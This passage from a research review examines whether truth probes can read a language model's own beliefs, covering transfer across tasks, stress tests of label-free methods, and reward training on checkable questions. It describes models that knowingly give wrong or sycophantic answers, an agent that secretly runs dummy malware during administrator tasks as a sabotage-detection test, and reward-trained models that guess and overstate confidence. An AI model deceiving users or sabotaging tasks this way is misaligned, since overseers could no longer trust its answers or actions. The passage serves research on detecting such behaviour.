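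Xiros and colleagues trained a "knowing" probe to predict whether a problem was really solvable and a "saying" probe to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. On the licence plates, the knowing probe predicted "unsolvable", while the saying probe predicted "solvable". Across seven models, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowing probe and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the saying probe. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was between 0.26 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

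Adding a statement to Gemma 4 31B's prompt that the problem was probably unsolvable changed only the saying probe's verdict in 55% of cases and only the knowing probe's verdict in 8%. Steering along these directions made Qwen models admit more often that a problem had no solution, but did not change Gemma's or Llama's answers.

This resembles choosing among candidate truth features, with labels that come from how the problems were made. But Xiros and colleagues trained the knowing probe on those labels, whereas a label-free search would have to find it without them. The probe may also have learned to detect traces of editing, since every unsolvable problem was an altered version of a solvable one.

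### Statements the model did not write

A self-correctness signal can be a candidate truth feature, but labels for whether the model's own answers are correct are a bad way to choose among candidates. Suppose a model fully believes every answer it writes. Its belief feature then rates all of them "true", including the wrong ones, so the feature's AUROC for self-correctness is 0.5. The difficulty signal in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.81, would be chosen over it by a wide margin. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and that a model need not represent this relation.

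Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the statements themselves, in matched true and false versions. To apply a self-correctness probe to one of these statements, they could ask the model whether it is true and combine the reply with the probe's rating. A reply of "true" with a rating of 0.8 gives the statement an 80% chance of being true, and a reply of "false" with the same rating gives it a 20% chance.

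This is useful only if the rating drops when the model knowingly gives a wrong answer. If the rating tracked only difficulty, it would stay high on an easy question, and the combined result would still be wrong. One could test this directly with the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to make errors when the name "Bob" appears, by asking the same easy question with and without "Bob" and checking whether the rating falls when the answer becomes wrong.

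The limited evidence on whether probes transfer between supplied answers and the model's own is discouraging. Kirin trained probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, then used them to predict which of the model's own answers were correct. On 16 questions, the probes scored between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing.

The arithmetic probes are more promising because one of them predicts the true sum regardless of what the model is about to write. In principle, researchers could compare that prediction with a sum written by anyone, such as "327 + 471 = 698", and mark the written sum false because its first digit should be 7. But this method requires an answer with particular digits to read out, which a claim such as "the plan will leave the wells safe" doesn't have, so a probe for such claims would need to detect a more general sign of truth.

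## Whether truth probes transfer between formal and factual statements

Truth probes trained on simple arithmetic often work well on simple facts, but transfer gets much worse when the statements need several steps of reasoning. This matters because choosing a truth feature with checkable questions only helps if the same feature marks truth on other subjects. The direction in activation space along which a linear truth probe's output rises is called a truth direction. Some studies find one that works almost everywhere, while others find a separate one for each task.

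### From arithmetic to geography

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) graded nine sets of statements by the number of steps needed to judge them. Half the statements in each set are true, and the false equations are off by at most 10, so they are not obviously wrong.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
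| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Counting for two countries | Exactly 2 of six cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
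| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Linear probes were trained at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The main results come from layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained there on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, although its training data contained no statements about cities. The score rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct.

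*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked a similar result that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Their probes, trained on statements comparing two numbers, judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons reached 49%, so wording doesn't explain the transfer.

The training data had to include both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55% in one with 70 billion. A probe that tracks whether the first number is bigger would make this mistake, because it gives "61 is larger than 54" and "61 is smaller than 54" the same score.

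### Where harder statements cause trouble

A probe trained on counting among two cities scored only 0.57 on counting among five. A probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. The two-city task may not teach a probe about counting, since the model can solve it by just checking whether both cities are in the country. This shortcut fails with three cities, and the score of a probe trained and tested on the same number of cities drops from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth city makes little difference.

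In arithmetic, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on two-step equations scored under 0.65 on three-step ones. The probe may have missed what the model knew, or the model may not have known the answers. When the prompt asked for a correctness judgement, even a probe trained on three-step equations reached only 0.59. They didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

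Arithmetic truth also accounts for little of the variation in the activations, even where a probe can detect it. The truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation for single facts, 1% for one-step arithmetic, and about 0.5% for three-step arithmetic. A search without labels might therefore find a more prominent feature and not include truth among its candidates.

All four models showed the same drop as difficulty increased. The harder statements are also longer, which may explain part of the drop. Larger models may be able to combine more steps before a probe reads their activations.

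### The layer and the prompt

A probe can be perfect on its own test and still have learned something other than truth. The probe trained on single facts was almost perfect by layer 4, but from layer 4 to layer 10 it scored close to 0 on negated facts. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result. It would label the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" false because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

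The reversal disappears in the middle layers. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under "not" and one that doesn't each account for about a third of the truth-related variation. By layer 16, the direction that doesn't reverse accounts for more. Probes for arithmetic and counting become accurate later still, so a layer that works for facts may be too early for the checkable questions.

The prompt also changes the direction. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question "Is the following correct?" were almost at right angles. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting a nonsense sentence or an instruction to read before each statement, but neither improved transfer the way asking for a judgement did. In the Gemma models, asking for a judgement mostly helped probes trained on counting, rather than arithmetic, transfer to simple facts.

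Some format changes matter less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes still scored 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B.

The probe's perfect score with the correctness question may come from detecting the answer the model is about to give, since the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the probe reads the activations at that point. Such a probe wouldn't help with a model that answers dishonestly. The directions were similar whether the prompt called for "True" or "Yes", so the probe isn't just detecting one particular word, but it could still be detecting the planned answer.

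### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of subjects, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Their statements cover definitions ("a triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic ("99 < 100"), fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on facts about the world.

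The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. The team labeled a response as lying if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert, and as honest if the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.

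This failure matters because the model's original view differs here from the human's stated view. But the model may sometimes have been persuaded. It deferred to the expert 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident or its original answer was correct. The results were similar for the questions it had originally answered correctly alone, which makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

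Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make the problem worse. In a comparison with slightly different probe settings, truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

For another dataset, the team told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against what the user asked for, so the team counted it as a lie. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, or 0.72 with its output reversed. Because the labels swapped true and false, a probe that partly tracks literal truth should score below 0.5.

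A probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even when a probe trained on one dataset fails to find it. That direction can't represent literal truth, because true statements have to score higher along it in the ordinary datasets and false ones have to score higher when the model is pretending. Finding it also required labels from every dataset, and researchers don't have labels for questions that nobody can check.

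### A better measure of similarity

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their directions. Ying and colleagues use a version that takes account of how much the activations vary, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' lists of weights. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each activation varies between statements and how each pair varies together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' weighted totals on the test statements.

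Suppose each activation has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting each term by its variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes give similar outputs because they put the same weight on the first number, which varies far more than the second.

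Real activations are similarly lopsided. Each list from Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in this data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between two probes in the remaining directions lower the ordinary cosine but have little effect on the probes' outputs.

To predict transfer, the team measured how similar each probe was to a reference probe trained on the target dataset. A weighted measure of similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the unweighted version.

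Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later explained why the relationship is so close. Let s be the distance between a probe's average totals for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the totals follow bell curves, true and false statements are equally common, and the reference probe separates them very well, then

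AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When s is 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. When s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, roughly AUROC = 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity. R² stayed above 0.93 in other layers, in two smaller models, and on tasks unrelated to truth. It fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was just the difference between the average true and false activations.

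The measure can't predict how well a probe will work on the vault, because training the reference probe requires labels from the target task. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference direction with a label-free method such as CCS, but researchers would then have to know which feature CCS had found. Computing the covariance matrix requires no labels, so researchers can still use the measure, as they can the disagreement rate, to compare two candidates on uncheckable statements.

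### One general direction or several added together

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that work on only some subjects. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. Afterward, new probes could still classify statements from their own dataset but did little better than guessing on the others. In a separate test, they erased information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes, which then worked on some of the remaining kinds but not others. They conclude that models contain truth directions that range from very broad to very narrow.

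A probe that works on many subjects may just be the sum of several narrow directions, which is possible if the model stores each group of facts along its own direction. In that case, training the probe on labels for theorems and programs would not lead it to include the direction for facts about wells.

Ying and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their general direction was poor at changing the model's answers. They shifted an 8-billion-parameter model's activations while it chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, shifting them along narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5%, while general directions lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, but they give little support to the idea that the general direction affects a model's behaviour as a belief would.

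### Why the studies disagree

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Among the probes they trained on seven datasets, those for factual recall transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own subjects. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements, multiple-choice questions and trivia.

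| Study | What the labels describe | Where the probe reads | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Supplied statements | All layers, mainly layer 25 | Simple arithmetic transfers to simple facts |
| Ying and colleagues | Supplied statements and the model's lies | Mainly layer 33 | Five kinds of truth transfer, two kinds of lie do not |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Mainly the last layer | Transfer only between similar tasks |
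| Bao and colleagues | Supplied statements, supplied answers and the model's answers | Mainly layer 12 | Simple statements transfer to question answering |

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. Like other probes of a model's own answers, those of Azizian and colleagues may detect how hard a question is, and what makes trivia hard has little to do with what makes word problems hard. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found that probes reading only the question couldn't predict success on school word problems. The two studies largely agree on factual recall.

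"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for the angles that Azizian and colleagues measured. Most of their cosine similarities were below 0.5, but two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so even 0.3 would show considerable overlap. In their data, ordinary cosine similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost on other tasks. A better measure might reveal more overlap, but the transfer scores would still be low.

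Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success in several tests, counting any AUROC above 0.5. By that standard, probes trained on ordinary statements worked on their negations for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B. They attribute the improvement to more capable models. They probed the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found truth still mixed up with the effect of "not", so probing such an early layer may explain some of that model's failures.

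Bao and colleagues tested a probe trained on simple statements as a filter for trivia answers. Keeping only the 80% of answers that the probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%.

Azizian and colleagues ran the test closest to our problem, training on six tasks and testing on the seventh. Performance fell substantially on every held-out task, and neither combining the six separate probes nor using small neural networks eliminated the drop. They also tried to accept fewer than 30% of wrong answers on new tasks, but the only method that reliably met this limit accepted just 24% of the right answers. Adding labels from the target task recovered most of the performance, since training on all seven tasks worked almost as well as training a separate probe for each. Joint training had worked similarly for Ying and colleagues.

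### Truth or informed human belief

Even the best transfer results don't show whether the probes track what the model believes or what informed people believe, because the two nearly always agree on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52". Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that labels record what people know, which may include facts the model never learned.

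Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and human belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared a truth probe with a probe that separated false statements people of a past era believed from statements they considered false. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. But an angle alone is weak evidence, and the beliefs of a past era are easier to distinguish from truth than those of informed people today.

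*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied probes trained on true and false statements to models' own answers. The probes' ratings could differ from the truth, but they predicted whether a model would retract an answer. This supports the view that the probes detect what the model believes, although probes that detected what a critical reader would reject might also predict retractions.

### Hard questions and faint signals

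Questions that people can't answer unaided would help separate the two signals, but linear probes are weakest on hard questions. The next table estimates how many checked answers researchers would need if the right candidate did only as well as some of the probes above. It assumes that there are eight candidates, that the other seven perform at chance, that a 1% chance of failure is acceptable, and that totals follow bell curves.

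| AUROC of the right candidate | Accuracy | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (simple arithmetic to simple facts) | 89% | About 85 |
| 0.65 (just above two-step to three-step arithmetic) | 61% | About 1,140 |
| 0.57 (two-city to five-city counting) | 55% | About 5,300 |

A computer can easily label 5,300 equations, but proving that many theorems would be expensive.

The most useful questions would take the model one step but be hard for a person to answer at a glance. Some of the one-step equations may qualify, since they include products of numbers below 100. Few people can tell immediately whether 37 × 86 is 3,182, but a model may recall or compute the answer in one pass. Poulis and colleagues don't report results for multiplication separately, but their data are public, so researchers could train a probe on the products alone and test whether it works on factual statements.

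## Experiments that train on checkable questions and test on others

The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues are the closest existing trial of choosing a truth feature with checkable questions. A probe trained only on comparisons such as "61 is larger than 54" could recognize many malicious computer commands. But when the same kind of probe was used on political statements, its classifications followed political leaning more than factual accuracy.

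Earlier results were more encouraging. For example, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts were generally more accurate on exam questions than probes trained on exam questions. Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard datasets make such methods look better than they are, because truth is the most prominent feature of the data, true and false statements are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these advantages.

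### Ways to use number comparisons

All the methods used Llama 3.1 models, which judged each statement without writing out reasoning. Some methods trained on labelled number comparisons, some on unlabelled questions of the target kind, and some on both.

| Method | Uses labelled comparisons | Uses unlabelled target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on comparisons | Yes | No |
| CCS | No | Yes |
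| PCA | No | Yes |
| Bootstrapped prompting | No | Yes |
| CCS and comparisons together | Yes | Yes |
| PCA ensemble weighted by consensus | No | Yes |
| PCA ensemble weighted by comparisons | Yes | Yes |

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the activations for the "no" version of each statement from those for the "yes" version and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Bootstrapped prompting shows the model examples labelled with its own earlier answers, then repeats the process with the new answers. To estimate upper limits on performance, the team trained a probe on the true labels of the target questions and wrote prompts with correctly labelled examples.

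The last method in the table comes closest to the proposal. It takes 128 or 256 candidate directions from PCA and scores each one on the comparisons. But it blends the candidates instead of picking one, giving each a weight proportional to

exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A candidate that classifies every comparison correctly gets 148 times the weight of one that performs at chance. If the other 127 candidates all perform at chance, the perfect one gets only 54% of the total weight. A candidate that gets every comparison backwards has an AUROC of 0 and gets almost no weight. PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true", so the method as described can give a good candidate almost no weight just because its sign is reversed.

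The comparisons are also a narrow set of checkable questions. They are Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, and probes trained only on these didn't learn to judge "smaller than" statements. But in preliminary tests, adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets made little difference.

### When something else is more prominent than truth

In the first stress test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to school word problems, each of which came with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor whose answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Other versions changed the punctuation or the tense of one solution. The team also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and comments from a news site.

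| Questions | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which solution is correct? | A professor's answer | Most methods lose over 10 points of accuracy |
| Which solution is correct? | Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| Which solution is correct? | Past or future tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Is the political statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All except PCA ensembles follow leaning more than accuracy |
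| Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity about as much or more |

The prompts stated plainly which property to judge. The methods did well when that property was political leaning or toxicity instead. Canavan and colleagues therefore suspect that the methods mostly find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, regardless of the property named in the prompt.

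The professor is the most worrying case for our purposes, because a probe that follows a professor's stated answer is a simple human simulator. The result also fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes barely detect sycophantic lies.

Combining the comparisons with CCS doesn't solve this problem, probably because the comparisons don't mention a professor. For example, if the human in the earlier probe t + 2h is the professor, the probe counts his opinion twice as heavily as the model's own view. He has no opinion on the comparisons, so the probe gets them all right, but on a word problem it gives his answer even when he is wrong. CCS doesn't penalize this either, because the professor's answers are just as consistent and confident as the correct ones.

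The comparisons can exclude a feature only if it gives wrong answers on them, which may explain why the combined methods helped in some tests and not in others. Even where the PCA ensembles succeeded, on political statements, the comparisons may have contributed little, since the ensemble weighted only by consensus seems to have succeeded too. Neither ensemble avoided toxicity in the news comments.

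One remedy would be to add a professor to the comparisons and make him wrong half the time, so that the probe t + 2h fails on the labelled data. Canavan and colleagues ruled out such fixes because researchers usually won't know which features will compete with truth. But researchers worried about human simulators already know that human opinion may compete with truth, so they can build it into the checkable questions.

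### When nearly all the examples are good

A company that wants to detect sabotage may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any harmful ones. The team imitated this situation with sequences of ten commands, each written mostly by an AI system doing a system administrator's task. In some sequences, the AI secretly downloads and runs a dummy malware file.

When at least 99% of the unlabelled sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't use these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It had an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, which is the study's best evidence that labels from checkable questions can help on a very different subject. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 when the sequences were balanced.

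Who wrote the commands is also a clue to the answer. A second, weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so detecting that model's commands would be enough to give an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on number comparisons couldn't have learned this clue from its training data, but differences in style may still have contributed to its score.

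On the mathematics solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well when they trained only on wrong solutions as when they trained on a balanced set, but they did much worse when they trained only on right ones. The first result is surprising because if every solution is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so subtracting the average "yes" and "no" activations, as CCS does, should remove much of the information about truth.

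### When a question has no answer

The last stress test mixes mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores in the middle.

To measure this, the team calculated how much of the variation in the mixed scores came from variation among the mathematics scores. If the mathematics scores are +1 or −1 in equal numbers and all the political claims score 0, the measure is 100%. If the political scores are also +1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%. Every method except the ceilings stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The ceiling probe, which the team trained to give 0.5 for political claims, did well on both this measure and AUROC.

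Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, explain these failures in two ways. Some label-free methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, a consistent and prominent difference unrelated to truth. Others treated the political claims as ordinary facts, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers correct.

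A researcher who used theorems to choose such a signal would see nothing wrong until the signal gave a confident answer to a question like whether the city divides its water fairly. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people most need the methods for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Alice, Bob and harder questions

Mallen and colleagues had gotten better results in 2023 with their "quirky" models. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 kinds of question. They trained each resulting model to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62.

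In the main test, the team trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, then applied them to Bob's hardest ones. It scored the probes on a scale where 0% is the average AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers (0.53) and 100% is that of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts (0.87). The best probe scored 75%, an AUROC of about 0.79. When only the name changed and the difficulty stayed the same, the best result was 89%.

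| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, using both answers to each question | 75% | – |
| Difference in averages, using both answers | 72% | – |
| Difference in averages | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

Alice's questions can't show whether a probe has learned the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. Bob's questions can, because the two differ. In middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the right answer, but in later layers they sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead. The team avoided most of these failures by using the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as in the best layer, a rule that requires no labels for Bob's questions.

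CCS and PCA need no labels, so they could also learn from Bob's hard questions, but training on them made both methods much worse. This suggests the proposal should search for candidates on questions the model answers reliably, even though the search uses no labels.

These probes had an easier task than a truth feature chosen with theorems would have, because probes trained on easy addition were tested on hard addition and never on a different subject. Bob's rules are also cruder than real human beliefs, and the models learned them in a brief fine-tuning that may not have changed most of their earlier knowledge.

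*MechELK* (2026), a later paper on reading hidden knowledge from activations, includes 1,200 quirky questions among its three benchmarks for the newer Llama 3 and Mistral models. It uses them to test a new method, so it isn't a replication of the 2023 result.

### Candidates that learn to disagree

A few labels can pick the right candidate only if training has produced it, and ordinary training may not. Lee and colleagues showed this with the pictures of waterbirds and land birds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% when they trained two classifiers to disagree, but 36.0% when they trained two independently and chose between them in the same way. Both of the independently trained classifiers had presumably learned to rely on the background.

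Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers so that knowing one's answer tells you as little as possible about the other's. If cows always stand on grass and camels on sand in the labelled pictures, one classifier can then learn the animal and the other the background. Simply training them to give opposite answers wouldn't help, because both could still rely on the background. One could call a new picture a cow because of the grass, and the other could call it a camel for the same reason.

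With four labels, this method beat two competing methods that used 128. But in a task with photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method that the researchers tuned using extra labels for each group.

Researchers could train truth probes the same way, so that all of them fit the theorems but disagree as much as possible about the vault. Choosing among the probes would be difficult, because Lee and colleagues usually chose among their classifiers using labels from the new kind of picture. They also describe a way to choose without such labels. In one task, each picture combines a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and a heat map shows which half a classifier relies on, so a person who knows that the vehicle matters can pick the right classifier.

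A similar check for truth probes would be to change the stated opinion in a prompt and see which candidate probes change their output. This doesn't require knowing whether the diamond is there. It would expose a probe that follows the professor's opinion, but not one that follows opinions the model infers for itself. A small change wouldn't prove a candidate wrong, because the model might have good reason to change its own view after hearing from an expert.

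### Rewarding the whole model for checked answers

Developers can also train the whole model on checkable questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer and gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. This often improves accuracy on other subjects a little, but it tends to make models overconfident and less likely to answer "I don't know".

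In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on five other sets of questions, including trivia, common sense and science. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Other accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Other calibration error |
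|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 47.8% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The same, after a warm-up on written examples | 72.2% | 43.8% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on other subjects by nearly five points but made calibration on them slightly worse. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the team started with a base model. When the team trained the model on questions about encyclopedia passages instead, accuracy on other sets hardly changed (from 53.3% to 53.9%), while calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

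The calibration reward for a stated confidence of q is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 at 100%. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and its stated confidence matches that answer's actual chance of being right, so calibration needn't reduce accuracy.

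Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict during training because changes that improve one can worsen the other. Both claims can be right, since the proof describes the best possible result, not the training that leads to it. Ma and colleagues separated the two goals, which matched the accuracy of standard training and greatly reduced overconfidence in mathematics and code. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) compares the model's forecast of its success with the checker's verdict and reports better accuracy and calibration, including on a multi-turn personal-assistant task.

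Damani and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model after ordinary reward training, to predict whether the model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.65 on mathematics and only 0.53 on other subjects. This does not suggest that training on checked answers had created a general signal for correctness, although the probe used the last layer and classified the model's own answers, both of which often transfer poorly.

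### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The standard reward encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get no reward, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of being right.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect with unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing fact. After training on about 40,000 competition problems, one Qwen model declined to answer 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. Three of the four models also declined to answer fewer than 10% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live.

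The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although the unanswerable problems in training were all mathematical. A Llama model declined 70%, up from 1%, and a small mathematics model declined 35%, up from 16%. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by five points or less.

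Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics and physics, so they didn't measure whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions. The apparently good transfer from mathematics to facts may therefore reflect some models learning to decline any question that wasn't mathematical. The labels were also imperfect. A language model rewrote the problems to make them unanswerable, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, about 87% truly were.

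Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining questions they shouldn't answer, including in mathematics and science. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that some claimed gains in skill shrink or disappear in fairer comparisons. For instance, a model can score higher by guessing instead of declining, without knowing any more.

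### Why a gain in skill doesn't identify a truth feature

A higher score on factual questions doesn't show that training has made the model report its own view. A model that reports its own view on everything earns the same reward on mathematics problems as one that does so only in mathematics and tells people what they expect elsewhere, because the reward depends only on the answer. The two also score about the same on trivia, where people know the correct answer and expect to hear it. For the same reason, JURY-RL's gains on academic subjects don't show that its training made the model report its own view.

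Training can also improve several candidate features at once. If the model gets better at science, both its own view and its idea of what a well-informed reader would believe become more accurate. The rise from 47.8% to 52.5% is consistent with the model basing its answers on either one.

Less honest output doesn't show that the truth feature has disappeared. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem has no solution but often answer anyway. The reward may have changed the model's answers while leaving its internal representation of the problem largely intact.

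Researchers could directly test how training on checked answers affects the features by running the small experiment with Lean's labels on the same model before and after that training. If the candidate chosen after training followed the fictional character's opinions less often than the one chosen before, training would have made the right feature easier to find.

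## Questions that AI systems have answered and people had not

AI systems have begun to settle mathematical problems that nobody had settled, so some checkable questions are beyond what people already know. But the models needed hours of work to reach these results, so researchers can't simply use them as labels for what a model believes when it reads a statement.

### Three meanings of "beyond people"

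A question is beyond a layperson if someone without special training can't answer it in about a minute without tools. It is beyond experts if specialists can't answer it within a set time, such as a day. It is open if nobody has answered it.

A question can stay open because few people have tried it, even if it isn't hard. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

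People can also easily be wrong about whether a question is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed.

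The table gives the highest grade that AI systems have clearly reached on each kind of checkable question.

| Kind of question | Highest grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and satisfiability puzzles | Beyond a layperson | Grid puzzles that people need a pencil to solve |
| Programs | At least beyond a layperson | Programming tasks marked by test suites |
| Factoring | Open, but only by running factoring software | RSA-260, with software that AI systems helped to adapt |
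| Constructions | Open | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| Theorems | Open | Problems posed by Erdős |

According to *FrontierMath*, from the research institute Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, AI systems still found high-school mathematics a challenge in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed for top experts.

These grades apply to models that can reason at length and often use software. There is much less evidence for models that have to answer in a single pass, even on questions that a layperson couldn't answer.

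### Five problems out of 68

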